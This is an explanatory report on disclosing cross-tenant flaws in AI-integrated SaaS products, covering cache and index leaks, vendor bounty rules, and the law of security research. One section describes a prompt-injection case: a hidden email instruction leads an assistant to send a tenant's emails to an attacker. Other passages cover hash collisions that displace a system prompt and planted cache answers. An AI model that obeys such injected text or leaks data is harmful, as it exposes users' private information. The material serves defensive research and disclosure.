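# Coordinated disclosure of cross-tenant flaws in AI-integrated SaaS products

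## What a cross-tenant flaw is and how disclosure works

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that a vendor runs and customers use over the internet. Most SaaS products serve all their customers from one installation, with shared programs, databases and often machines. Each customer organisation, or each account where individuals sign up, is a tenant. Tenant isolation is the set of controls that stop one tenant from reading or changing another's data. A cross-tenant flaw is a single flaw that lets someone reach the data or functions of tenants other than their own. Such flaws are usually handled through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and agrees with them on when to make it public.

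In many products the isolation comes down to one condition in a database query. Suppose a document service keeps every customer's files in one table, and a user opens document 4812. The server might run either of these queries:

```sql
SELECT body FROM documents WHERE id = 4812;
SELECT body FROM documents WHERE id = 4812 AND tenant_id = 77;
```

With the longer query, a user from tenant 77 gets the document only if tenant 77 owns it. The server also has to take the tenant's number from the login session, because users can edit anything their browser sends. With the shorter query, anyone with an account can read any document by changing the number in the address bar. The missing tenant check can go unnoticed for years because ordinary users only follow links to their own documents.

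The chapter *Cross-Tenant Isolation & Provider-Side Vulnerabilities* of the online book *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* describes AttachMe, a flaw of this sort in Oracle's cloud. Oracle rents out virtual disks, each with an identifier that customers don't treat as secret and that turns up in public code. When a customer attached a disk to a machine, the service checked that the customer had permission to attach disks, but not that the customer owned that disk. An attacker could therefore attach another customer's disk and read and write to it, provided the disk was detached or shareable. Asking for the disk's details returned an error, so a tester who tried only that more obvious request would have concluded that isolation held.

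### Three flaws that reports confuse

People use "cross-tenant" loosely for at least three problems, which differ in whose data was exposed and who has to act.

AttachMe is an example of broken isolation, where one tenant can read another tenant's data across a boundary that the vendor operates. One flaw in a shared component can cause this, and the fix belongs in that component.

The same defect or secret can also exist in every tenant. If a vendor sets up each customer's workspace with the same default administrator password, an outsider who learns it can open every workspace without crossing from one to another. The OMIGOD flaws in Microsoft's Azure cloud were similar. They were in an agent, a small background program that Microsoft installed on customers' Linux machines when the customers switched on certain management features. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* ranks OMIGOD among the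 most severe cases it covers, even though no attack went from one tenant to another, because the defective agent was on every affected tenant's machines. Each of those machines also had to be patched. Many customers did not know the agent existed, and it was unclear whether they or Microsoft was responsible for patching it, so many machines stayed vulnerable for a long time.

Prompt injection is the third source of confusion. A language model cannot reliably separate the text it should work on from the instructions it should follow, so an attacker can hide instructions in the text. Suppose an attacker emails an employee of company B. B's AI assistant summarises the inbox, follows the hidden instructions, and sends the contents of other emails to a web address that the attacker controls. The leak is serious, but the assistant was authorised to read those emails and had no access to any other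 company's data. The attacker can send the same email to company C, which makes the leaks look like a repeated defect, but each one still needs its own malicious email and exposes only one tenant's data.

A useful check for any vulnerability report is whose permissions the assistant used to fetch the data. If it used tenant B's own permissions, and they covered only B's data, isolation probably held. If the assistant instead holds a credential that covers more than one tenant, the underlying flaw is broken isolation, and prompt injection only triggers it.

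### Where AI features let tenants' data mix

cside, a web-security company, argues that data bleeding between tenants is an old bug, and that AI vendors are making room for more of it. Demand outruns hardware, so they add caches, routers and proxies, and each layer holds state that one mistake can hand to the wrong customer. cside has security products to sell, but the argument fits most of the mechanisms below. They are largely old web or operating-system flaws in a new place. The newer parts are caches that match by meaning, guesses about a stranger's prompt from the speed of an answer, and software with wide access that an attacker can steer in plain language.

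**The KV cache.** A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a server handles a request in two stages. In the prefill stage the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, and in the decode stage it produces the answer one token at a time. For every token the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and each new token depends on the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The server stores these in GPU memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) states that, for a text of $n$ tokens, the cache cuts the work per decoding step from $O(n^2)$ to $O(n)$. This means that doubling the length of the text roughly doubles the work per step instead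 of quadrupling it.

The cache uses a lot of memory, and vendors save money by packing many requests into it. Cloudflare, which runs AI models and other software for customers on shared machines, halved the precision of the stored numbers for one model, Kimi K2.6. The same hardware could then hold 64 requests at once instead of running out of memory beyond 32, and the cost per token fell by roughly 30%. According to Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, hundreds of requests read and write pages of the same physical cache, and at its volume even a one-in-a-billion bookkeeping mistake would occur regularly.

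Such a mistake exposes data because servers usually leave old contents in memory pages until a later request overwrites them, since clearing memory takes time. A request that reads a page it never wrote therefore reads what is left of someone else's prompt. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* that Cloudflare's Workers AI service leaked customers' text this way in 2026. Programmers have known about this class of bug for decades, but the symptom here is unusual because the user receives a fluent answer containing someone else's material, with no error message.

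As a countermeasure, Cloudflare gives each page a tag that changes whenever the page passes to a new request. Before reading, the server compares the tags with the ones it expects and aborts the request if they differ. Cloudflare found that the check lowered throughput and raised latency by less than 1% each. But it enables the check per deployment, so a customer can't assume that a given model runs with it.

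**Prompt caches.** Vendors can also use prefix caching, which keeps keys and values after a request ends so that the next prompt with the same opening skips that part of the work. Chu and colleagues list cache lifetimes of five minutes for Anthropic's Claude, an hour by default for Google's Gemini, and hours to days for DeepSeek. Customers' data doesn't mix if the vendor runs a separate cache for each customer. If customers share a cache, a match still doesn't give the later customer any text it didn't type itself. But the answer starts sooner, so an attacker can tell that somebody recently sent the same opening and use this to guess a prompt piece by piece. Timing attacks on caches are an old technique, but using one to reconstruct a stranger's prompt is new.

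Separate caches delay responses, which helps explain why a vendor would have users share one. When Chu and colleagues gave each user a private cache, the wait for the first token grew by 2.3–8.9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3–38.9% on one with 70 billion.

All of this assumes that the cache finds true matches, but Wu, Ying and colleagues showed in *Cache Me, Catch You* that it might not. Some servers looked up cached text by a hash, a short number computed from the text, and used hash functions that let an attacker find different text with the same hash. In vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, finding a prompt with the same hash as another took about half an hour on two processor cores. The model then worked from the attacker's cached text instead of the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions. vLLM has since adopted a fix.

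Semantic caches are designed to match more loosely. They store complete answers and index them by embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a new question is close enough to an old one, the customer gets the stored answer and the model doesn't run. If tenants share such a cache, tenant B can receive an answer that the model wrote from tenant A's documents. Isolation has to prevent cross-tenant writes as well as reads, because one tenant could also plant false answers that another receives. Wu and colleagues planted false answers in GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, and 75% of the lookups in their test hit a planted entry at a realistic similarity threshold.

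They also give a rule for building caches safely, and it applies to all the types above. The key under which the server files an entry should be

$$k = H(S(d, m), \mathit{id})$$

where $S$ turns the input $d$ and its metadata $m$ into a string of bytes, $H$ turns that into a lookup key, and $\mathit{id}$ names the tenant. Two different tenants must always get two different keys. A cache that leaves out $\mathit{id}$ has the same bug as the document query that leaves out `tenant_id`.

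**Vector indexes.** Many products let a model answer questions about a customer's own documents. The product cuts the documents into passages, computes an embedding for each, and stores the embeddings in a vector index. When a user asks a question, the product fetches the nearest passages and adds them to the prompt. If one index holds every tenant's passages, each search needs a filter on the tenant. Without it, the search returns the closest passage regardless of who owns it. This is the same missing check as in the document service, but it is harder to notice because the user never sees the passage, only an answer that the model composed from it, in which a single figure may come from another company.

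**Code-execution sandboxes.** Vendors offer sandboxes, closed-off environments on shared machines, where AI agents can run the code they write. In September 2026 Cloudflare fixed a flaw in its Containers service, on which its Sandboxes product runs. *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how the flaw worked. The system allocated disk space in 64-kilobyte blocks, which returned to a shared pool when a customer's container ended. Cloudflare had turned off the step that normally wipes a block before the next customer gets it. When researchers wrote 4 kilobytes to a newly allocated block and read back all 64, the other 60 still held a previous container's data.

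That flaw has little to do with AI. Shared services ran strangers' code long before agents wrote any of it. *Cloudflare Pages, part 2* (2022) describes how Assetnote's researchers took secrets from the system that builds customers' websites and gained full control inside the build container. Agents change the volume of such code and who reads it before it runs, and often nobody does.

Chat products and AI coding tools often show a preview of the model's output as a working web page, which may contain a script. If the preview runs under the same web address as the product, the browser lets that script act with the viewer's login. Someone in tenant A can then share a preview with someone in tenant B and use B's session when B opens it. This is cross-site scripting, one of the oldest web flaws, except that a model wrote the script. It doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds, because the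 script fetches data with B's own permissions, but a boundary that should have kept A's script out of B's session has also failed.

Some products render the preview on the server, which introduces another old flaw, server-side request forgery. The attacker supplies an address, and the vendor's server fetches it from inside the vendor's network. A public note from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists such a flaw in SGLang, a popular open-source program for serving models. SGLang doesn't check the image address in a request, so an attacker can use it to reach internal services and secrets.

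**Connectors and agents.** An assistant is more useful when it can reach a customer's email, files and sales records, but it needs credentials to do so. A single credential that covers every tenant is dangerous. Azure's API Connections, which link customers' automated workflows to services such as Salesforce and Slack, relied on one. According to *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, all tenants' connections sat on one shared server, and an Azure management component called that server with a token valid for all of them. A direct request for another tenant's connection failed. But an attacker could give the component a path with a few `../` steps that led from the attacker's own connection to the victim's, and the component would use its token to fetch the victim's data.

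Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a program uses its own wide authority on behalf of someone who has less. An AI agent that serves all tenants through one service account has the same weakness, but an attacker doesn't need a clever exploit and can try ordinary sentences, including sentences in a document that the agent will read later. Separate credentials for each tenant limit the damage, but they don't help much if one company stores them all. In August 2025, attackers used third-party integrations to reach hundreds of organisations, all customers of the sales-software company Salesloft. Cloudflare was among the victims and lost data from its Salesforce account, mostly customer support tickets.

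### The ordinary sequence of disclosure

Three documents form the written basis of coordinated disclosure. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports from outside and publishes advisories. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the vendor's internal work, from checking a report to releasing a fix. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from Carnegie Mellon, where CERT/CC is based, is more practical than the two standards. It covers reporters and coordinators as fully as vendors and explains what to do when someone stops answering.

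The reporter, usually the person who found the flaw, tells the vendor about it. The vendor is responsible for the product and has to fix it. A coordinator, such as CERT/CC or a national cyber-security agency, steps in when the reporter can't reach the vendor, when the two disagree, or when several vendors share the flaw. Customers normally learn of the flaw last, and if they run the software themselves, they then have to install the update.

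Coordinated disclosure has five stages: report, triage, fix, notice and publication. In triage, the first review, the vendor decides whether the report is valid, in scope and urgent. Notice means telling the people who were exposed or who have to act.

The Containers case went through the sequence in twenty days. Oren Yomtov of the security firm Accomplish reported the flaw on September 4, 2026, through Cloudflare's bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports. Cloudflare turned wiping back on, and on September 14 the researchers confirmed that their method had stopped working. According to The Hacker News, however, old data remained in blocks that running containers already held and in stored disk images that new containers could inherit. Publishing that day would have disclosed the flaw while customers' data was still on the disks. Cloudflare then retired every running container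 disk and cleared the stored images, finishing on September 19. On September 24 Cloudflare (2026) published its account and told customers they did not need to do anything.

### What changes when the vendor hosts the software

The standard sequence was developed for software that customers install. A vendor releases an update, thousands of organisations install it at different speeds, and attackers study it in the meantime. In a hosted service, one repair protects everyone at once. Oracle closed AttachMe within 24 hours, and customers didn't have to do anything. The vendor can also switch a feature off before it understands the bug. When a Google researcher told Cloudflare in February 2017 that its servers were leaking data, Cloudflare disabled one of the features behind the leak within 90 minutes, and the public heard of the leak five days after the report, according to eWeek's *Cloudflare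 Moves Quickly to Patch Data Leakage Flaw*. By contrast, Cornelißen points out that companies that run SGLang on their own machines have to install a new release themselves, and that older versions get no fix.

The drawback of this convenience is that customers can neither patch the system nor look inside it. They have no version number to check and no server logs to search. After the Containers flaw, Cloudflare searched the disk records it had kept and found only authorised tests. The Hacker News noted that Cloudflare did not say what period those records cover or when the unsafe setting began. Customers cannot work out either one. They also cannot judge how thoroughly a repair fixes a flaw. Microsoft responded to the API Connections flaw by forbidding `../` in the path, which Attacking Cloud Service Providers describes as a patch on one form of a structural flaw.

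Hosting also makes the researcher's position harder. Someone who suspects a bug in installable software can test a private copy without affecting anyone else, but a hosted product usually exists only as a live system with real customers on it. In the Containers tests, Cloudflare chose the server each time, the researchers could not choose whose leftover data they got, and 18 of 24 attempts found data from earlier containers. Their scripts output only counts and format checks, never file contents, but the tests still had to read other customers' disk blocks to produce those counts.

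## What vendor policies and the law allow a tester to do

Accessing other people's computer data without permission is a crime in most countries, and a good motive is often no defence. A researcher who wants to test a live product therefore starts with the vendor's vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what outsiders may test, how they should report flaws and what the vendor promises in return. The most important promise is the safe harbour, a commitment not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and within set limits.

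### What AI vendors publish

Many AI vendors have no vulnerability disclosure policy. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) compiled a list of 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists for nine categories of AI software. For each company, they searched security.txt files (small files in which a website names its security contact), the major bug bounty platforms and the web. They found no channel for outside reports, not even an email address, at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% took reports without paying for them, and the remaining 21 companies gave only a contact address. The share without a channel was highest among sellers of data-science and machine-learning platforms, at 68%, compared with 8% among companies that provide the models themselves.

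Only 48 companies, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI in their rules. Piao and colleagues counted how often those rules placed each kind of AI flaw in or out of scope:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
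| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (text that the model invents) | 1 | 6 |

Every vendor that mentioned access to other customers' data accepted reports about it, though the counts are small. The wording of a report can still matter, because one flaw may fit several rows of the table. If an injected prompt makes an assistant fetch another company's files, a vendor might refuse the report as prompt injection or accept it as unauthorised data access.

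Some of the reasons vendors gave for refusing reports also bear on cross-tenant work. Google rejects jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session, which isn't true of a flaw that exposes someone else's data. Meta excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", which could rule out leaks from a shared cache because they depend on what other customers were doing at the time. A vendor that excludes hallucinations may close a report of a real leak if its staff mistake the leaked text for one.

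Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors state which AI reports they want, although eight of them send these reports to a separate address and don't pay for them. The 115 "silent" vendors accept security reports but don't mention AI in their policies. They may still act on an AI report. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, fixed a flaw that let an injected prompt run code even though its policy did not mention AI. The 103 "restrictive" vendors are the 96 without a reporting channel and seven, including Tripadvisor, that reject AI reports. The label is harsh for a start-up that has never considered the matter, but neither the 96 nor the seven give a tester permission.

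About 54 companies, or one in five of the whole sample, had a policy that included a safe harbour. Safe harbours appeared in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of the others.

The study's data ends in August 2025, and some vendors have changed their policies since. It listed OpenAI among the companies that excluded AI issues from their paid programmes. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, OpenAI wants reports of access beyond a user's permissions, which would include cross-tenant flaws, to go to its older security bounty.

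### Microsoft's rules, clause by clause

Microsoft sells both SaaS and AI, and its rules are unusually explicit about tenants. Its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on November 20, 2026, contain the contract terms. A separate page of rules of engagement governs testing.

The scope covers every online product and service that Microsoft owns or manages, including AI services, except those of LinkedIn, GitHub and Activision Blizzard, which have their own programmes. Microsoft encourages testers to create trial tenants and test the boundary between them. Testers may also try to break out of the shared containers behind some Azure services, or get round the restrictions in an AI product's system prompt. All of this testing must take place in tenants that the tester owns or has explicit permission to test.

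Testers may not access other customers' data without explicit written consent "from the owner". Microsoft's list of forbidden items includes documents, metadata, names, configuration files and system logs, so a tester may not look at another customer's file names, even without opening the files. Testers also may not use other people's passwords or keys, even ones that have already leaked publicly.

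Microsoft requires anyone who breaks out of a shared container to stop at once and report it. Anyone who reaches someone else's data by accident must stop, notify Microsoft, delete the data and acknowledge the access in the report. Microsoft allows an initial proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw is real, but forbids anything further, such as listing internal files, collecting secrets or moving on to other machines. Under these rules, the researchers who found Cloudflare's Containers flaw would probably have had to stop at their first success. Because they repeated the test, they and Cloudflare learned far more about how common the leak was than they could have from a single success.

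While Microsoft works on a fix, the researcher may not share the report with third parties or submit it to a conference. The researcher must also withhold detailed attack code for 30 days after the fix. A researcher who sets Microsoft a deadline loses the bounty. The ban on telling third parties has no exception for exposed customers, so Microsoft decides whether they hear of the flaw before it is fixed.

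In the safe harbour, Microsoft promises not to take legal action or alert law enforcement over "accidental or good faith violations" of its terms. It also declares that research within those terms is authorised under federal and state anti-hacking laws. But Microsoft alone decides whether a violation was in good faith, and it can change the terms at any time. It warns that it cannot bind third parties, including those whose "information" the research involves, which on a plain reading covers its customers. The terms also cap what a participant can recover from Microsoft at $100, though this may matter less than it seems, since a researcher would mostly need the safe harbour as a defence and would rarely sue over it.

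Anthropic has similar rules in its bounty policy of May 7, 2026. Testers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, should avoid the content of any data on Anthropic's systems, and must report any inadvertent access. Anthropic, too, is the sole judge of good faith. Its policy is more generous in that later changes don't affect flaws a researcher has already disclosed, and researchers may report similar flaws to other vendors, which helps when the fault lies in a component that many vendors use.

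Anthropic's condition that testers comply with all applicable laws is circular, because whether a test was lawful can depend on whether Anthropic authorised it. Microsoft also prohibits breaking the law, but avoids this problem by treating research within its terms as authorised for the purposes of that rule.

In spring 2026, a researcher known as Chaotic Eclipse ignored Microsoft's rules and published YellowKey, a method of opening encrypted Windows drives with a USB stick, before Microsoft had a fix. Windows Central's *An insanely myopic move* recounts that Microsoft responded by saying its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against "these actors". After security researchers protested, Microsoft announced that it did not intend to pursue people for conducting or publishing research. The retreat suggests that some of researchers' safety comes from vendors' need for their goodwill.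 But no customer's data was at stake in this dispute, and a customer whose data a tester has read may feel no such need.

### United States law

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes people who obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have. Someone with an ordinary account on a SaaS product is authorised to use the service, so a cross-tenant test mostly raises the question of whether they exceeded their access.

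In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read that part of the Act narrowly. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that this did not violate the Act, however bad his reason, because he was entitled to use the database. It likened the test to a gate that is either up or down. The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022) summarises the ruling as limiting the law to people who had no authority to reach the data at all.

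The ruling helps a tester who uses their own account in ways the vendor dislikes. It is less helpful to one who opens another tenant's files, particularly if the vendor neglected to build an access check. In the earlier example of a document service with no tenant check, the gate could be considered up, because nothing stops the user, or down, because the document plainly belongs to somebody else. The Court left open whether only technical barriers count or contracts and policies do too.

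Under the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the Justice Manual, which the Department of Justice revised in May 2022, federal prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as user accounts, and the defendant knew the facts that made the area they accessed off limits. The barrier doesn't have to work, and the Department remarks that the technology all too often "permits" the access when people break this law. Prosecutors may, for example, charge a user of a web service who is allowed to access only their own account but accesses someone else's. The Department's announcement of the revision used the example of "other users' emails". A cross-tenant test that reaches a stranger's data closely fits both examples.

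What protects the tester is an exception. Prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct consisted of good-faith security research and that the defendant intended it as such. The Department takes its definition from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights, and it has three elements:

- The person accesses the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw.
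- They do so in a manner designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- They use what they learn primarily to make that class of products or services, or its users, safer.

The second element concerns how someone planned the test, which matters when an accident happens. A tester who set up two test tenants of their own and still received one stranger's record has a much better argument than one who downloaded a thousand records to show how bad the flaw was. Research for the purpose of extortion never qualifies.

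The Department of Justice states that its policy creates no right enforceable in court, so a defendant can't have a case dismissed because a prosecutor ignored the exception. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors, who work under their own computer-crime statutes. Washington State excludes "white hat security research" from its definition of unauthorised access, but a tester can't assume that other states do the same.

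The policy also does not affect civil claims, as the legal news service Mondaq notes. Under the CFAA, a private party can sue over unauthorised access that caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year, and the cost of investigating and responding counts towards that amount. A customer that hires forensic specialists after hearing about a test could reach it in days, even if the tester did no damage.

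Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of them. The bills regulate developers and place no direct prohibitions on researchers. But Michigan's HB 4668 would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". In response, a developer may block customers whose security testing looks like an attack.

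### European and British law

The European Union's NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, gives researchers help with reporting flaws but no binding protection from legal action. Under Article 12, each country names one of its computer emergency teams as coordinator. The team helps reporters find and contact the vendor, negotiates disclosure timelines and accepts anonymous reports. The directive's preamble encourages countries to adopt guidelines on not prosecuting researchers and to exempt them from civil liability, but it isn't binding, so a tester's legal position depends on the country.

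Belgium has gone furthest in making legal protection depend on disclosure. Under its law of April 26, 2024, researchers don't commit the usual hacking offences if they act without fraudulent or harmful intent and do no more than they need to verify the flaw. This applies even if the vendor has no disclosure policy. Researchers must send a short notice to the organisation responsible and to the national cyber-security centre within 24 hours of discovering the flaw, and a full report within 72 hours. The first deadline is easy to miss for a tester still working out whether a model's output is leaked text or a hallucination. Researchers may not publish without the centre's consent.

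Portugal added an exemption for security researchers to its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025, published in December 2025. Researchers must look only for flaws they did not create, seek no profit beyond normal professional pay, and report immediately to the system's owner, to whoever is responsible for any personal data involved, and to the national cyber-security centre. Within ten days of the repair, they must delete any data they obtained. The exemption doesn't cover processing personal data in ways that break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. This may be the hardest condition to meet in a SaaS product full of customer records.

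German law is much riskier for testers. Section 202a of the criminal code punishes people who, without authority, get past a safeguard to reach data that isn't meant for them. In 2021 a freelance programmer investigating a problem for a client of the software firm Modern Solution found a database password in plain text in the firm's program. It also gave access to the records of the firm's other clients, with data on almost 700,000 online shoppers, so this was a cross-tenant flaw in the strict sense. The local court in Jülich fined the programmer €3,000 in January 2024, and the regional court in Aachen upheld the conviction that November. The courts treated the password as a safeguard even though anyone with the program could read it.

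The German justice ministry published a draft reform in the same month. It would have treated access as authorised if the researcher intended to find and report a flaw and needed the access to do so. The governing coalition collapsed within days, before parliament could pass the draft. The next coalition promised legal certainty for security research in its 2025 agreement, but a tester in Germany should check that an exemption has become law before relying on it.

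In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence, with no defence for research in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, pledged to create a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, Computer Weekly reported. In February 2026 opposition MPs tried to commit the government to a formal review of the question (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). In the King's Speech that May, the government announced its plans to amend the Act.

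*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, published by the news site The Record, cites people briefed on the plans as saying that the defence would apply only to scanning internet-facing systems, and only for British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, which about 300 people held. Researchers would also have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, so they could not stay within the defence and also produce the working proof of concept that Anthropic, for example, requires with every report. They would have to run their tests personally, and the government had not addressed whether a test by an AI agent would count. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

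### Whether a vendor can consent for its customers

A vendor can protect a tester in two ways. It can authorise access to its computers, which makes the access lawful from the start, or it can promise not to take legal action over unauthorised access. Such a promise covers only the vendor's own claims. *Safe Harbor*, a standard clause that the disclose.io project publishes for vendors to attach to their policies, is expressly limited to legal claims that the vendor controls.

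Much therefore depends on whether a vendor can authorise access to its customers' data. Arguably it can, because anti-hacking laws mainly concern access to computers, and the vendor runs the computer. The Department of Justice will not charge access "without authorization" if anyone with the authority to permit the access did so. Britain's Computer Misuse Act likewise accepts consent from any person entitled to control access to the data. If one such person's consent is enough and the vendor qualifies, the tester does not need the customer's.

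The argument that a vendor can authorize testers to read customer data is weak when the vendor merely stores that data. Customer contracts usually require the vendor to keep the data confidential. Under the GDPR, a vendor that processes personal data for a customer may do so only on that customer's documented instructions. A vendor that invited outside testers to read the data would breach these obligations, and it probably cannot give testers a permission it doesn't have.

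Large vendors don't try to authorise access to other tenants' data. Microsoft requires consent from the data's owner, and Anthropic tells testers to keep away from the data. A tester who reads another tenant's records therefore goes beyond what the vendor authorised. The tester is then protected only by the vendor's promise to forgive accidents and honest mistakes, and the customer has made no such promise.

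A customer whose data a tester reaches could sue the tester under the CFAA or state law, or complain to the police. A tester who copies personal data may also have to answer to a data protection authority under the GDPR. The risk is probably smaller than this suggests, because a customer whose data a careful test left unharmed has little to recover in court and would have to explain why it was suing the person who found the flaw. But that customer may be in another country, hear of the test months later, and have no way to tell the tester from a thief.

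Researchers reply that they have to prove a flaw exists, because vendors routinely refuse to act without proof. To get it without accessing other customers' data, they usually attack a second tenant of their own. That doesn't work for flaws like the one in Cloudflare's Containers, where the tester can't choose whose data comes back.

Vendors say testers should ask first if they are unsure whether a test is allowed. Microsoft treats doing so as a significant factor in judging good faith. If a report affects another company's service, Microsoft shares details with that company only after it has promised in writing not to take legal action against the tester. This would be difficult to do with customers whose data was exposed, because breach notification law may require the vendor to tell them even if they make no such promise.

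Prosecutors point to their discretion over whether to bring charges. In Britain, a researcher whose company works with the police told The Record that they had raised concerns with a senior officer after accessing a criminal's network. The officer said not to worry, because the Crown Prosecution Service would take the public interest into account. Researchers and industry groups object that nobody can run a business or buy insurance based on such an assurance.

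A vendor could partly close the gap by having each customer agree in its contract not to take legal action against testers who follow the disclosure policy. This would bind the customer, but not the people whose records the customer holds. Legal exemptions like Belgium's protect testers better against criminal charges because they don't depend on anyone's consent, but they apply only in the country that grants them. A researcher in Brussels who tests an American product with German customers may still have to consider all three countries' laws.

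### Protecting research on AI systems

Most safe harbours originated in conventional security testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. It notes that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but has not done the same for AI safety research. Earlier that year, Longpre and other researchers asked AI companies to commit to a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspensions. A suspension can be worse for someone testing tenant isolation than for most researchers, because it can lock them out of the test tenants that hold their evidence.

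The main argument for protecting testers is that developers can't find every serious flaw themselves. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *FLARE-AI* that outsiders bring different expertise and independence, and that more people looking means more flaws found sooner. The history of cross-tenant flaws supports them, since outside researchers found both the Containers flaw and Cloudflare's 2017 leak. The main argument against protection is that criminals will also call themselves researchers, which is reportedly the British government's worry about a broad statutory defence. The American definition partly addresses this worry because it depends on how someone tested and what they did with the results, not on what they call themselves.

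In many countries, possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime whatever the reason, so acting in good faith may not protect a tester. A tester who reads leftover customer data can't know in advance whether it contains such material. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws, and only one gave guidance on it.

The bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, which its client companies can adopt alongside an older one for ordinary security research. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith researchers from terms of service that would restrict their research and promises not to sue or report them. If someone else takes legal action against them, the company also promises to make their good faith known on request. HackerOne earns its money from such testing,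 but it also had a legal reason for launching the safe harbour. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the Justice Department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

The new statement changes little for cross-tenant flaws, because broken isolation is already an ordinary security flaw. It helps most when a model returns text that may belong to another customer and the tester can't yet tell whether it was leaked or made up. HackerOne's definition covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so the vendor can't argue afterwards that the tester was only studying hallucinations.

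HackerOne also holds that a vendor should not be the only judge of good faith and should not withdraw protection retroactively. Microsoft and Anthropic do not meet the first standard, though Anthropic runs its bounty on HackerOne's platform.

The AI statement doesn't resolve the question of customers' consent. It covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and it doesn't bind third parties. This is a particular problem for AI products, which often send prompts to one company's model and fetch files through another company's connector, so a tester may need permission from every company involved. OpenAI, for instance, requires people who test how its products work with outside tools to follow those third parties' terms, according to Help Net Security.

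### Who could act against a researcher

| Who | Under what | What protects the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Anti-hacking and copyright law; its terms of service, including account suspension | The safe harbour, though the vendor may be the sole judge of good faith |
| Another customer | Civil claims under the CFAA, state law or privacy law | Staying out of that customer's data, or the customer's own consent |
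| A model or connector supplier | The same laws, and its own terms | That supplier's own policy |
| US federal prosecutors | The CFAA | The 2022 charging policy, which no court will enforce |
| US state prosecutors | State computer-crime law | An exemption where the state has one, as in Washington; otherwise the vendor's authorisation, for its own systems |
| Belgian or Portuguese prosecutors | National hacking offences | The statutory exemption, if the researcher meets every condition and deadline |
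| German or British prosecutors | Section 202a; the Computer Misuse Act 1990 | The vendor's authorisation, for its own systems; prosecutors' discretion |
| A European data protection authority | The GDPR | Not collecting personal data, and promptly deleting any that turns up |

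## Proving the flaw without reading other customers' data

Testers usually prove a cross-tenant flaw within vendors' rules by opening two accounts, putting something recognisable in one, and trying to reach it from the other. If they succeed, isolation has failed, and they have read only their own data.

### The two-account method

1. Open two accounts in separate tenants. Two users in one organisation won't do, because colleagues often share data by design. Give each account its own browser profile, so that a leftover login can't produce a false result.
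2. Plant a marker in the first account, such as a document containing 16 random letters and digits. Check that no sharing setting gives the second account access to it.
3. Try to reach the marker from the second account.
4. Stop at the first success.
5. Record every request and response, with the time, the account and any request number the server returns. Start recording before the first attempt, because the decisive request may not work twice.
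6. Delete anything that belongs to someone else, and remove the marker once the vendor no longer needs it.

Testing the document service with the missing tenant check takes one request. The tester saves a document in tenant 77, notes its number, and asks for that number while logged in as tenant 78.

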